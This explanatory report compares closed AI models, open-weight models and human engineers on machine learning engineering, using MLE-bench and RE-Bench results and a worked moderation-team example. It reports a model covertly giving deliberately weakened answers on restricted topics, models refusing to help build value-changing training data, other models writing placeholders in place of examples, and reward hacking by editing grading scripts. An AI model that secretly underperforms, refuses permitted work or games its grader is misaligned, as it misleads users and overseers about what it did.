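# How much the best AI models add to machine learning engineering, compared with open-weight models and human engineers

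## What is being measured, and against whom

Machine learning engineering is the work of preparing data, writing training code, running experiments and improving a model until it meets a stated goal. People used to do all of it, but language models now do a growing share. The strongest are closed models, which customers can use through a service run by the developer or a cloud company but cannot download. How much these models add, compared with a downloadable model or a skilled engineer, matters in practice to anyone who has to do without them.

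Suppose a small team runs the moderation filter of a discussion site. To test the filter, the team wants a language model that can write thousands of abusive messages in the slang its users use. It asks the best closed model to put together the training examples and run the training, but the model declines because the examples would themselves be abuse. The team can download another model, pay an engineer or do the work without help. What does it lose by doing one of these instead of using the closed model?

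Models do sometimes refuse roughly this kind of work. In *Refusals that could become catastrophic*, a one-day project, the author asked several models to help produce training data that would give an AI system different values. Anthropic's Claude models usually refused and other developers' models did not, although the author warns that the behaviour was inconsistent and the test small. The models that agreed to help were not always useful. When the training data was supposed to show a model that never refuses, the other developers' models often wrote placeholders instead of harmful examples, which would probably have spoiled the training.

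Companies sometimes restrict the engineering itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automated checks on requests about building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the restricted topics, which include pretraining pipelines (the code for a model's first, largest stage of training) and the infrastructure that spreads one training run over many machines. Anthropic says it worries that such help would speed up other developers who lack matching safeguards. Flagged requests go to a less capable Opus model, and the user sees a notice, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Users saw no notice at launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model at first gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests, and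 that Anthropic stopped hiding the limit about a day later, after researchers protested. A team that doesn't know its answers are weakened has no reason to look for help elsewhere. Anthropic estimated that the checks affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, and the moderation team's modest job would probably not be affected.

### From a pile of text to a trained model

The team starts with several thousand messages that its moderators removed over the years. Someone has to strip out names, delete duplicates and label each message by the kind of abuse it contains. Someone also has to keep some of the messages out of training, because a model can memorise what it trained on, and only unseen messages will show whether it learned anything general.

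The team fine-tunes a small existing language model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on the new examples. The training code feeds in the messages in batches. For each piece of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the code computes the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to what actually came next. The code then shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The engineer picks the size of each shift, the number of passes through the data and a batch size that fits in the processors' memory.

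The first run crashes because the team misjudged how much memory it would need. The next run finishes with a good loss curve, but the model produces the same insult over and over because the cleaning missed near-copies of one message. A worse fault is a near-copy that appears in both the training data and the held-out set, which makes the test score excellent but unreliable. Much of the skill lies in correctly guessing the cause of a disappointing or suspiciously good result. The team then fixes the data and trains again, until it meets its goal of having moderators take at least 60 of 100 model-written messages for real ones.

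Every round uses up some of the budget, meaning the time, computing power or money allowed for the attempt.

A language model produces only text. To do machine learning engineering, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and rules for working in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A language model that works in such a loop without a person steering each step is called an agent. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so any result measures the model and harness together. Elicitation is the effort researchers put into bringing out what a model can do, through the harness, prompts or further training.

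The main substitute for a closed model is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and train further. Its developer can't withdraw a copy that someone already has. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that models that never refuse have become more accessible and more popular in recent months, so the moderation team could find a willing model, though it may not be capable.

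### Three comparisons that people run together

The question "How good is AI at machine learning engineering?" can refer to at least three comparisons. The first is between a closed model and an open-weight model given the same job, harness and budget. The second is between an agent and a human engineer, which requires a human baseline, meaning the result of people attempting the same task under recorded conditions. The third is between an engineer who has AI and the same engineer working without it.

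The answers can differ. An agent might be a worse engineer than anyone on the team and still save them half the week by doing the tedious data cleaning while they think about the labels. It might also beat them on every separate task but hardly speed up the project, if the team spends most of its time waiting for processors. A closed model could be much better than an open-weight one at a job that both do too badly to be useful, or that both already do well enough.

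Comparing an engineer's work with and without AI measures uplift, which is the change in a person's or team's output caused by having an AI system rather than a stated alternative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing meanings of the term, some about human performance in general and others about dangerous capability in particular. It also objects that the word makes improvement sound like the expected outcome, when uplift can be negative. The guidelines recommend specifying the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual (what people would have had otherwise), most of which are missing from a claim like "AI doubles productivity."

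For the moderation team the counterfactual is whatever it would turn to next. What it loses is the marginal contribution of the best closed model:

**marginal contribution = V(best closed model) − V(best available alternative)**

V is the value of what the team ends up with under each option, including any work by its own people. The closed model is compared with the best available substitute, so its marginal contribution is the smallest gap between it and any substitute. That contribution is therefore small if an engineer could do the job nearly as well, even when open-weight models are far behind. Adding a substitute can reduce the marginal contribution but never increase it. If a substitute does better than the closed model, the marginal contribution is negative and the team has lost nothing from the refusal.

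A model also has to be available to the particular user to count as an alternative. In June 2026 people complained that Fable 5's checks sometimes sent them back to Opus. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* replied, "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, but Anthropic gives it only to vetted partners, so nobody else could have used it instead. *Refusals that could become catastrophic* makes a similar point about AI developers, who may be unable to switch to a rival's model because of bans, the risk of leaks, or training systems that only a specialised model can handle.

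Decisions about what a model should refuse can also take into account how much it adds to what people could do without it. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, lists counterfactual impact among the factors to weigh when a request could do harm, with freely available information as the example.

### Points, dollars and months

V can be a score at a fixed budget, the cost of reaching a fixed score, or the date at which a level is reached. A lower cost or an earlier date is better, so the subtraction is reversed for those two. The choice can completely change the impression, as the invented figures below for the moderation team's job illustrate. Spending covers model fees, computing and wages, and the score is the number of messages out of 100 that moderators take for real.

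| Spent | Closed-model agent | Open-weight agent | Engineer without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | 54 | 20 |
| $2,000 | 64 | 57 | 45 |
| $3,000 | 65 | 59 | 60 |
| $4,000 | 66 | 60 | 68 |

With $1,000 to spend, the team scores 60 with the closed model and 54 with the open-weight one, its best alternative at that price. The closed model's marginal contribution is 6 points, which seems small. The contribution looks larger if the team must score 60. Reaching that score costs $1,000 with the closed model, $3,000 with the engineer and $4,000 with the open-weight model. The engineer is now the best alternative, and doing without the closed model triples the cost.

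Suppose the first closed model to score 54 on a $1,000 budget appeared in May, and the first open-weight model to match it appeared in October. Measured by date, the gap is five months, and the loss starts to look temporary.

All of these descriptions of the invented world are correct. The cost figure is so large because the open-weight curve is nearly flat, which makes a few extra points very expensive. If the curve flattened out below 60, no amount of spending on open-weight models would close the gap, and the replacement cost would be infinite. The date figure depends on the pace of progress. Closed models in this example went from 54 to 60 in five months, or 1.2 points a month, and the gap in points is that rate multiplied by the lag. If progress were twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, open-weight users would be 12 points behind. For general capability, Epoch AI, a research organisation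 that tracks AI progress, reports both the difference in index points on a given day and the number of days since the leading model was last not clearly better than today's best open-weight one. The lag depends on how strictly "clearly better" is defined, even when the scores are the same.

Which version to use depends on who is asking. Knowing that the lag is only five months doesn't help a team with a deadline on Friday, but the length of the lag is nearly all that matters to an official who wants to know how long a restriction will hold back a capability. With cost, it also matters who would have paid. For harmful projects, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests estimating how much time the project takes without the AI assistant and how many people would spend that much time on it, then repeating the estimate with the assistant deployed and subtracting.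 The same reasoning applies to harmless projects. When the closed model declines, a team with $5,000 loses $2,000 but still gets its 60, while a team with $1,500 doesn't get it at all.

In the table, the closed-model agent is ahead of the engineer at $3,000 and behind at $4,000. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which an agent and human labour produce the same improvement. Above that budget, human labour produces more improvement for the same money. Linear interpolation between the table's entries puts the horizon at about $3,700 for the closed model and $2,900 for the open-weight one. The result of a test at a single budget could therefore favour either the agent or the engineer, depending on which side of the horizon the budget falls. A real team would use both, and METR expects engineers who use agents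 efficiently to do better than either alone, but only an experiment can establish whether engineers do use them efficiently.

### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Running it gives a single V, for one model in one harness on one budget. Calculating the model's marginal contribution requires running the alternative under the same conditions and subtracting its score. If the model scores 60, its marginal contribution is 50 if the alternative scores 10, and zero if the alternative also scores 60.

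V itself may be inaccurate. Contamination, the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data, raises a score for the same reason that a near-copy in the moderation team's held-out set would. Reward hacking also raises the measured score, but without achieving the intended goal, for instance by editing the grading script. Weak elicitation lowers the score. The model that was scored may also not be the one that answers the user. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs about as well as the unrestricted Mythos 5 when its checks don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do.

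Benchmarks also need a goal that a program can score, and METR points out that such goals are hard to define for many parts of AI research. In the moderation team's case, somebody had to decide that they should measure realism and that 60 was enough. In a benchmark, the designers have already made those decisions for the agent. METR adds that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems and still be unable to improve code that experts have already heavily optimized.

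| Kind of study | Closed against open-weight | Agent against engineer | Engineer with AI against without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run on several models | Yes, if harness and budget match | Only with a human baseline | No |
| Score against money spent, for agents and people | Yes, if both kinds of model run | Yes, across a range of budgets | No |
| General capability index | Yes, but not for this work specifically | No | No |
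| Randomised trial with engineers | Only if a group works with an open-weight model | No | Yes |
| Survey of engineers | Rarely | As opinion | As opinion |

The randomised trial, which assigns engineers or their tasks to conditions at random, comes closest to measuring what the moderation team wants to know. But its control group usually works without AI, whereas the team would have an open-weight model. Following the guidelines' wording, a trial for this case would measure the effect of the best closed model on the number of convincing messages per $1,000, for engineers who have fine-tuned models before, compared with the same engineers using the best open-weight model.

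Such a trial would be awkward to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants in a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines now show AI output to people who didn't ask for it. Engineers assigned to the open-weight model would be similarly tempted to use the closed model, which they could easily open in a browser.

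## MLE-bench: past Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions, where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset that an organiser posts. A finished competition leaves behind the data, a scoring rule and a ranking of the entrants, which are most of what a benchmark needs. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built MLE-bench at OpenAI from 75 of these competitions. They picked them by hand from 586 candidates, choosing problems that resemble current engineering work.

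The agent receives the competition's description and data, and normally has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It must submit predictions for test examples whose answers it can't see. Where Kaggle keeps the original test answers private, as it often does, the researchers made a new test set, usually by holding back a tenth of the public training data. A program then scores the predictions and works out where they would have ranked on the competition's final leaderboard.

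Kaggle awards medals by rank, and MLE-bench applies the same thresholds to agents:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus 0.2% of teams |

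The headline result is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have reached at least bronze.

Chan and colleagues also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution to each problem, excluding training time. They put 22 competitions at under two hours, 38 at two to ten hours and 15 at more than ten. The first 22 make up MLE-bench Lite. Running all 75 once takes 1,800 hours of processor time, which helps to explain why much of the recent work uses only Lite. Two of the Lite competitions ask for a model that detects insults or toxic comments, a task similar to that of the moderation team's filter.

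### One competition, from recordings to a grade

In MLSP 2013 Birds, another of the Lite competitions, the task is to identify which bird species are audible in sound recordings. The score is ROC-AUC, roughly the chance that the model ranks a recording with a given bird above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trace how an agent running their own model worked on this problem. The agent first reduced each recording to a set of audio features and used them to train LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. This scored 0.58, barely better than guessing. The agent then switched to PANNs, networks already trained on large collections of sound, and used their output in place of its own features. Next it fine-tuned AST, a newer pretrained audio network, on the bird recordings. Finally it adjusted the training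 schedule and averaged several saved versions of the network, which brought the score to 0.964.

The agent has to judge each of these steps on data it has set aside. In the original MLE-bench set-up, it can ask a server whether its predictions file has the right format, but the server doesn't return a score. Only the one file it submits at the end counts towards the medal.

The rules require the agent to make its predictions with a model it built, rather than from memory, and forbid it to look up solutions online. Chan and colleagues check the agent's logs for violations and compare its code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition. They disqualify an attempt if its code is more than 60% similar to any of them.

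### From 16.9% to the current leaders

The best result in 2024 was a medal rate of 16.9%, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle problems. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B reached 3.0% in the same harness.

The harness mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, compared with 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, both general-purpose harnesses. Agents using those two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out.

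OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard in its code repository, *mle bench*. In April 2026 the leader was Disarray, an agent that combines four closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It won medals in 77.8% of all 75 competitions and 90.9% of the Lite ones. OpenAI marks the top two entries because their developers acknowledge using leaked test labels. In one competition, where the task is to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, a field with the giver's username reveals the answers and makes perfect predictions possible.

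The best entries without that mark tie at 61.3%, and both rely mainly on Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The best entry with an open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale in the ML-Master 2.0 harness, scores 56.4%. MLEvolve, one of the two Gemini agents, leads the DeepSeek entry by about five points on Lite and seven on the middle group, but they tie at 42.2% on the hardest competitions. The two used different harnesses and MLEvolve had half as much time, so these gaps don't show the effect of the model alone.

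The best scores on Lite can't rise much further, as Disarray won medals in 20 of its 22 competitions. OpenAI's known issues include a label leak in only one of the 22, the pizza competition. In three others, the top and median scores are so close that a tiny difference in accuracy can decide whether an entry gets a medal, and a much better model might gain nothing. OpenAI plans to fix the known faults in a second version, but has not fixed them yet so that old and new scores stay comparable.

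### Open and closed models in one harness

The most useful recent comparison comes from Du and colleagues, who ran open and closed models on Lite in their own harness. Each agent had 12 hours per competition and an H200, a powerful data-centre processor. They also give results for two general-purpose coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows the main results, including those for MLExpert, which Du and colleagues trained from an open-weight Qwen model, and for that Qwen model itself.

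| Model | Type | Medal rate in Du and colleagues' harness | Gold, silver, bronze | Medal rate in a coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 77.3% | 13, 3, 1 | 72.7% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 72.7% | 10, 5, 1 | 68.2% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 72.7% | 13, 3, 0 | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 72.7% | 14, 2, 0 | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| MLExpert | Qwen model after further training | 72.7% | Average of three runs | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
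| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 37.9% | Average of three runs | 42.4% (Claude Code) |

In the shared harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.5 points higher than the best open-weight models. The appendix gives only one result for each of the larger models, so the lead is a single medal, 17 against 16. GPT-5.6 Sol won as many golds and as many silvers as GLM-5.3, and one more bronze. Kimi K3 won more golds than either model.

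The difference could easily have disappeared in a second run. MLExpert was run three times, and the spread of its results implies that a single run typically scores about 4.5 points above or below the average, which is equivalent to one competition out of 22. For the untrained Qwen model, the typical gap is about 9.5 points.

The uncertainty is larger if the 22 competitions are treated as a sample of similar problems. If each model has about a 75% chance of a medal and every attempt is independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 22), or about 13 points. Three runs per model would reduce it to about 7.5 points, which is still more than the gap. It would take about 33 runs per model for a gap of this size to be twice its standard error. The formula probably overstates the error, because both models attempted the same competitions and some are easy for everyone.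 Even so, one run each isn't enough to rule out a substantial lead for either model.

In the coding harnesses, GLM-5.3 scores 77.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7%. Taken literally, this makes the closed model's marginal contribution negative. However, the two models ran in different harnesses and probably on very different hardware. Du and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 themselves but took the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Kimi K3 in Claude Code from *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which reports using a consumer graphics card limited to 12 gigabytes of memory. Hardware made little difference in 2024, when GPT-4o did about as well with no graphics processor as with two, but Chan and colleagues found no sign that it had tried to use the second one. The agent in the bird competition was fine-tuning audio networks, and the graphics processor's memory can limit that kind of work.

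GPT-5.6 Sol and the best open-weight models appear roughly level on these 22 problems. The gap was much larger in 2024, when o1-preview led Llama 3.1 405B by 26 points on the same Lite competitions in the AIDE harness. It is less clear whether the very best closed model is also level with the open-weight models, because Du and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model and so have no score for Fable 5.

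*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a newer result, a score of 90.3 on Lite, for a 320-billion-parameter model that its developers list on Hugging Face, a site for downloading models. This score is hard to compare with the results above because it is the HumanRank, the share of human entrants that the agent beat, which doesn't convert into a medal rate. An agent can beat 90% of entrants on average and still miss several medals. *Frontis-MA1* reports both measures for one agent, which had a human rank of 81% and a medal rate of 71%.

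### How further training closes the gap

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a small team to run on its own machines. The Qwen model is much easier to run because it has 35 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion at a time. Without further training, its medal rate was 37.9%. With that as the open-weight baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol's marginal contribution would be 39 percentage points. Du and colleagues closed almost all of that gap by training the Qwen model in three stages.

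In the first stage, the model learned to imitate recordings of agents writing code and using tools on general tasks. This raised its medal rate to 47.0%.

The second stage used only 636 recordings of stronger models working on machine learning and scientific problems, and brought the rate to 62.1%. All 412 recordings of machine learning engineering came from GLM-5.2, a predecessor of GLM-5.3, so this part of the training didn't depend on a GPT or Claude model complying with requests. Many of the tasks were old Kaggle competitions, and the researchers removed any that overlapped with MLE-bench. They also discarded recordings in which the agent's best entry would have ranked too low on the competition's leaderboard. If an agent found a good solution and then made it worse, they cut the recording off soon after its best entry so that the model wouldn't learn to do the same.

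In the third stage, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. A run can last for hours and contain dozens of decisions, some good and some bad. Rewarding only the final result gives every decision the same credit and leaves the training processors idle until runs finish. The team instead grouped the model's actions between one experiment result and the next, and rewarded each group as soon as its result came in.

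A crash that the model caused earned −1, and a valid entry below the medal threshold earned −0.4. A bronze or silver medal earned 1, and a gold earned 2. The researchers added 0.2 if the entry improved on the previous valid one and subtracted 0.2 if it was worse. Because the model kept changing during a long run, they also adjusted for the difference between the version that had taken an action and the version being trained. This stage raised the medal rate from 62.1% to 72.7%. Two more conventional reinforcement learning methods, starting from the same point, lowered it to 56.1% and 60.6%.

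The total improvement is about 35 points with a standard error of about 6, so it is far more certain than the one-medal gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the skill carries over to other settings. This matters because the rewards were tied to medal thresholds, so the model could have learned to collect Kaggle medals without becoming a better engineer. The improvement is nearly as large in Claude Code, a harness it didn't train in. On ten problems from published scientific papers, the trained model beat the published result by more than 10% in five cases and the original model in none, though the trained model had only one run. On 12 problems that ask for a better algorithm within a fixed program, the average score rose more modestly, from 0.32 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

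Other groups have had similar success. *Frontis-MA1* describes a different way of training the same Qwen model, which raised its medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6% in an unchanged harness. A stronger version of the harness raised it to 71.2%. The developers say they are releasing the weights, so a team could use the trained model without repeating the training. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to artificial tasks.

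Small open-weight models without such training look much worse. In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran seven open-weight models with 8 to 122 billion parameters on the Lite competitions. Each model won medals in two to six of the 22 competitions (9% to 27%), at a cost of $0.24 to $1.90 per competition. The hardware explains part of the shortfall, because every program had to run on a laptop with no graphics processor. An ensemble of the five smallest models won four medals at a cost of $1.42 per competition. In each round, every model in the ensemble proposed a program, and the best program became the starting point for the next round.

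Open-weight results on the same 22 competitions therefore range from 9% to 77%, depending on the model, its training, the harness and the hardware. The upper end is the relevant figure for anyone who can rent GLM-5.3 from a hosting company or download a model already trained for this work.

### The people on the leaderboard

A medal does not prove that an agent has matched a skilled engineer. In a competition with thousands of teams, a bronze means beating nine-tenths of them, and many Kaggle regulars are very good. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. But in a competition with 200 teams, 80 qualify for bronze, and some of the others may have submitted one entry and lost interest.

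A leaderboard also isn't a human baseline in the sense used here, because it doesn't show how many people were on a team, what hardware they had or how many hours they worked. Chan and colleagues note that contestants often have weeks or months, while the agents have a day or less. This difference in time puts the agents at a disadvantage.

In other respects the comparison favours the agents. The bird competition took place in 2013, before LightGBM, PANNs and AST existed, so the agent used methods that were unavailable to the people it competed against. An engineer the moderation team hired today could use those methods too, and would probably place well above the 2013 bronze threshold. MLE-bench has no score for that engineer, so it can't show how much the closed model adds beyond what that engineer could do.

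MLE-bench's rough difficulty estimates suggest that the team would need to pay for less than two hours of an experienced engineer's time to get a sensible solution to a Lite competition. Improving that solution enough to win a medal could take much longer, and the benchmark doesn't estimate that time.

Kaggle organisers have already chosen the metric, cleaned and documented the data, and separated out the test answers. An agent could therefore win a medal in every competition without showing that it would have caught the near-copies that the moderation team missed.

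### Contamination

The competitions are public, and contestants publish many of the winning solutions as code and discussion posts. A language model may have read them all in training, and this contamination could let it recall answers or ideas. Chan and colleagues saw some recall of answers in early experiments, when GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset on the Titanic's passengers after seeing the first few. The rule that predictions must come from a trained model guards against this. Recalled ideas are harder to deal with, because a model that remembers which approach won can write new code for it, which the plagiarism check won't detect.

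Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether familiarity with the competitions improved GPT-4o's results. They first measured how familiar its base model was with each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, using the average probability the model assigned to each successive piece of the text. GPT-4o did no better on familiar competitions than on unfamiliar ones. They then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove names and other clues to where the problems came from. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

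These results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but neither test is conclusive. If a model had learned equally useful ideas from every competition, all its scores would be inflated and the first test would show no correlation. The second test changed only the descriptions, and a model might still recognise a competition from its data files. GPT-4o also won so few medals that memory can't have been helping it much. Chan and colleagues don't promise the same for later models, which may have made better use of their training data. Du and colleagues kept MLE-bench competitions out of their own training data, but they couldn't control what the Qwen model had been trained on before they started.

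Contamination can also hide a difference between two models. If both were trained on the winning solution to a competition, both are likely to win a medal, even if one would do much better on a new problem. The moderation team's problem has no published solution, so the near-tie on Lite may understate how much the team would lose without the closed model.

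## RE-Bench: seven research-engineering problems and timed experts

Unlike MLE-bench, METR's RE-Bench has a human baseline. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave agents and human experts the same seven problems and compared their scores over equal amounts of time. The problems are closer to an AI company's work than most Kaggle competitions are. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes RE-Bench as measuring whether agents can automate a single day of engineering.

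METR calls each problem an environment. It consists of a machine, some working code and a program that scores the result.

| Environment | What the participant has to do | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Make a function run as fast as possible on a graphics processor | Running time |
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Speed up a fine-tuning script without changing the model it produces | Running time |
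| Scaling law experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger model, and the loss it would reach | Loss |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | Loss |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled the table that links words to their internal representations | Loss |
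| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Use reinforcement learning to improve a small model's answers to questions | How often a larger model prefers the answers |
| Rust programming contest | Write a harness that gets GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the language Rust | Success rate |

No environment needs more than six graphics processors, and the Rust environment needs none. Some of the problems are deliberately odd. Neev Parikh, one of the benchmark's designers, admitted in a podcast interview recorded in December 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, that nobody would really have to build a language model without division. But no tutorial explains how to do it, so a model can't have memorised the answer and has to devise one.

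### The kernel problem

A kernel is a low-level program that runs one function on a graphics processor. Training a model repeats the same few functions a huge number of times, so METR considers slow kernels a bottleneck in AI development.

The participant gets a simple version of the function that is correct but slow. The processor can do arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, but it often has to wait for them to arrive from memory. A simple program might read a long list, store an intermediate result, and then read that result back for the next step. A faster kernel loads a piece of the list into the small, quick memory beside the arithmetic units, does all the steps there, and stores only the final answer. The engineer has to choose the size of each piece and how to arrange the data so the processor can fetch it efficiently.

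Participants can write the kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, or in Triton, a language that handles some low-level details. Tests check that the new kernel still computes the right function, and the scorer times it. The participant then revises the kernel and tries again. According to Parikh, the best human and agent solutions used Triton. OpenAI's o1-preview got the highest score of any participant, human or AI, on this problem. A METR staff member later studied all the solutions and used ideas from several to write a faster one.

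### The scale and the experts

The code that participants start with scores 0, and a reference solution scores 1. The environment's designer, who usually knew the field well, wrote the reference solution over a period of between a few days and a week. Better solutions score above 1. The designers made the first improvements easy so even a weak attempt would give some information. Going from 0.5 to 1 therefore usually takes much more skill than going from 0 to 0.5.

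METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, whom it recruited from its staff's professional contacts, graduate students and its own job applicants. It tried to give them problems in their own fields. Wijk and colleagues report that 24% of the attempts matched or beat the reference solution and 82% scored above zero, while the remaining 13 or so achieved no measurable improvement. The average score after eight hours was 0.64, according to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025).

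The experts could use the internet, including language models, so their scores are those of engineers with access to 2024 chatbots. The same people would probably do better with a good open-weight model from 2026. Parikh also expects that the very best engineers, some of whom work at leading AI companies and couldn't be recruited by METR, would score substantially higher than these experts.

### Best-of-k

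Under best-of-k scoring, an agent splits its time budget into k separate attempts, each starting from the original code with no memory of the others, and only the highest score counts. Four 30-minute attempts fill a two-hour budget, 16 fill eight hours and 64 fill 32 hours. To estimate the best-of-k score, METR draws k attempts at random from a pool of finished ones, keeps the highest score, repeats this many times and averages the results.

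If each run has a chance p of finding a good solution, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 19% in two hours, 56% in eight and 96% in 32. If p is zero, because the model never tries the right approach, extra runs don't help. In practice, the agents' average scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the time budget doubled.

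The models of 2024 did much better with 16 fresh starts than with one eight-hour run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 30-minute runs in METR's own simple harness, while o1-preview did best with two-hour runs in AIDE, the harness used for the best early results on MLE-bench.

Best-of-k can also reward luck. In the scaling law experiment, the agent submits a prediction without seeing its score, and if it guesses often enough, one guess will be good. METR dropped this problem when it tested DeepSeek-R1. Google DeepMind keeps it but averages the runs instead of taking the best one.

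### Why the experts overtook the agents

With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

Parikh attributes the early part of this pattern to how people and agents begin. The experts spent most of the first two hours reading the code and looking up what others had tried, and made little improvement in that time. An agent would write a solution within minutes and often had some improvement after a quarter of an hour. The experts' reading helped later, when they could make larger changes to code they understood. The agents tended to stay with their first idea. One repeatedly ran out of processor memory without working out how to manage it. Others built on an assumption they had never checked, and their results got steadily worse.

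METR asked the experts for a good result within two hours and the best possible one by eight. It acknowledges that having both aims may also have hurt their performance at each point.

The later part of the pattern has a different cause. Nobody worked for 32 hours, so METR used best-of-k for people too, taking the best of four different experts' eight-hour attempts as the 32-hour score. That score is higher than the eight-hour score because experts differ a lot. If each had a 24% chance of matching the reference, a random group of four would include at least one who matched it 67% of the time. An engineer who spent four days on a problem would remember the first three, and might do better than the best of four strangers or might run out of ideas. A team that hires one engineer for a day should expect about the average of 0.64, and to get the 32-hour score it would have to pay four people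 and keep only the best result.

METR measured budgets in hours because that was the simplest way to treat people and agents alike. An eight-hour agent run cost an average of $123 in model fees, about a fifteenth of what METR paid an expert. Human and agent scores would therefore cross at a different point if the budget were measured in money, as it is in METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

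Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to check whether its models are close to automating AI research. According to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the agent gets 16 two-hour attempts at each problem, a total of 32 hours, and the company leaves out the two problems that require internet access. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode.

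These scores probably put the agents level with METR's experts at 32 hours, or slightly ahead. The best agents of 2024 reached only about 0.6 even with 64 hours, and the experts scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours, so the experts can't have averaged much more than 1.2. If the five problems are about as hard as the full seven, Gemini 3.1 Pro has caught up with the best of four experts, and if experts still overtake the agents, they now do so at around 32 hours or later.

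With so few problems, one exceptional result can raise the average. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the LLM Foundry script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution.

Anthropic has a similar task, in which a model has to speed up code that trains a language model. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Its models made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The second result is hard to convert into human working time, because later doublings in speed usually take longer than earlier ones. A fourfold speed-up is two doublings, so each takes a person two to four hours on average. At that rate, a 52-fold speed-up, which is about 5.7 doublings, would take 11 to 23 hours. The models are closed, so their results don't show what an open-weight model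 could do with the same code.

### Open-weight models on RE-Bench

In early 2025 METR ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, on six of the problems. With 16 hours per problem, it did about as well as an expert at the 28th percentile. OpenAI's o1 reached roughly the same level in one hour.

R1 therefore needed about 16 times as many hours as o1 to reach the same score. METR also estimated that open-weight models cost 5 to 28 times less to run than the closed models they matched on its tasks. If that price difference also held against o1, R1's model fees would have been between about half and three times o1's, but the graphics processors would still have had to run for 16 times as long.

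R1 did much better on METR's other tasks, which cover general software work and cybersecurity as well as AI research. It slightly outperformed o1-preview on them, so a general measure of ability would have missed most of the gap in research engineering. R1 also made basic mistakes, sometimes inventing the output of a command it had never run, and it struggled to debug its own code. METR suspected that fairly simple further training as an agent would help a lot, which fits the large gains Du and colleagues later got by training a small Qwen model.

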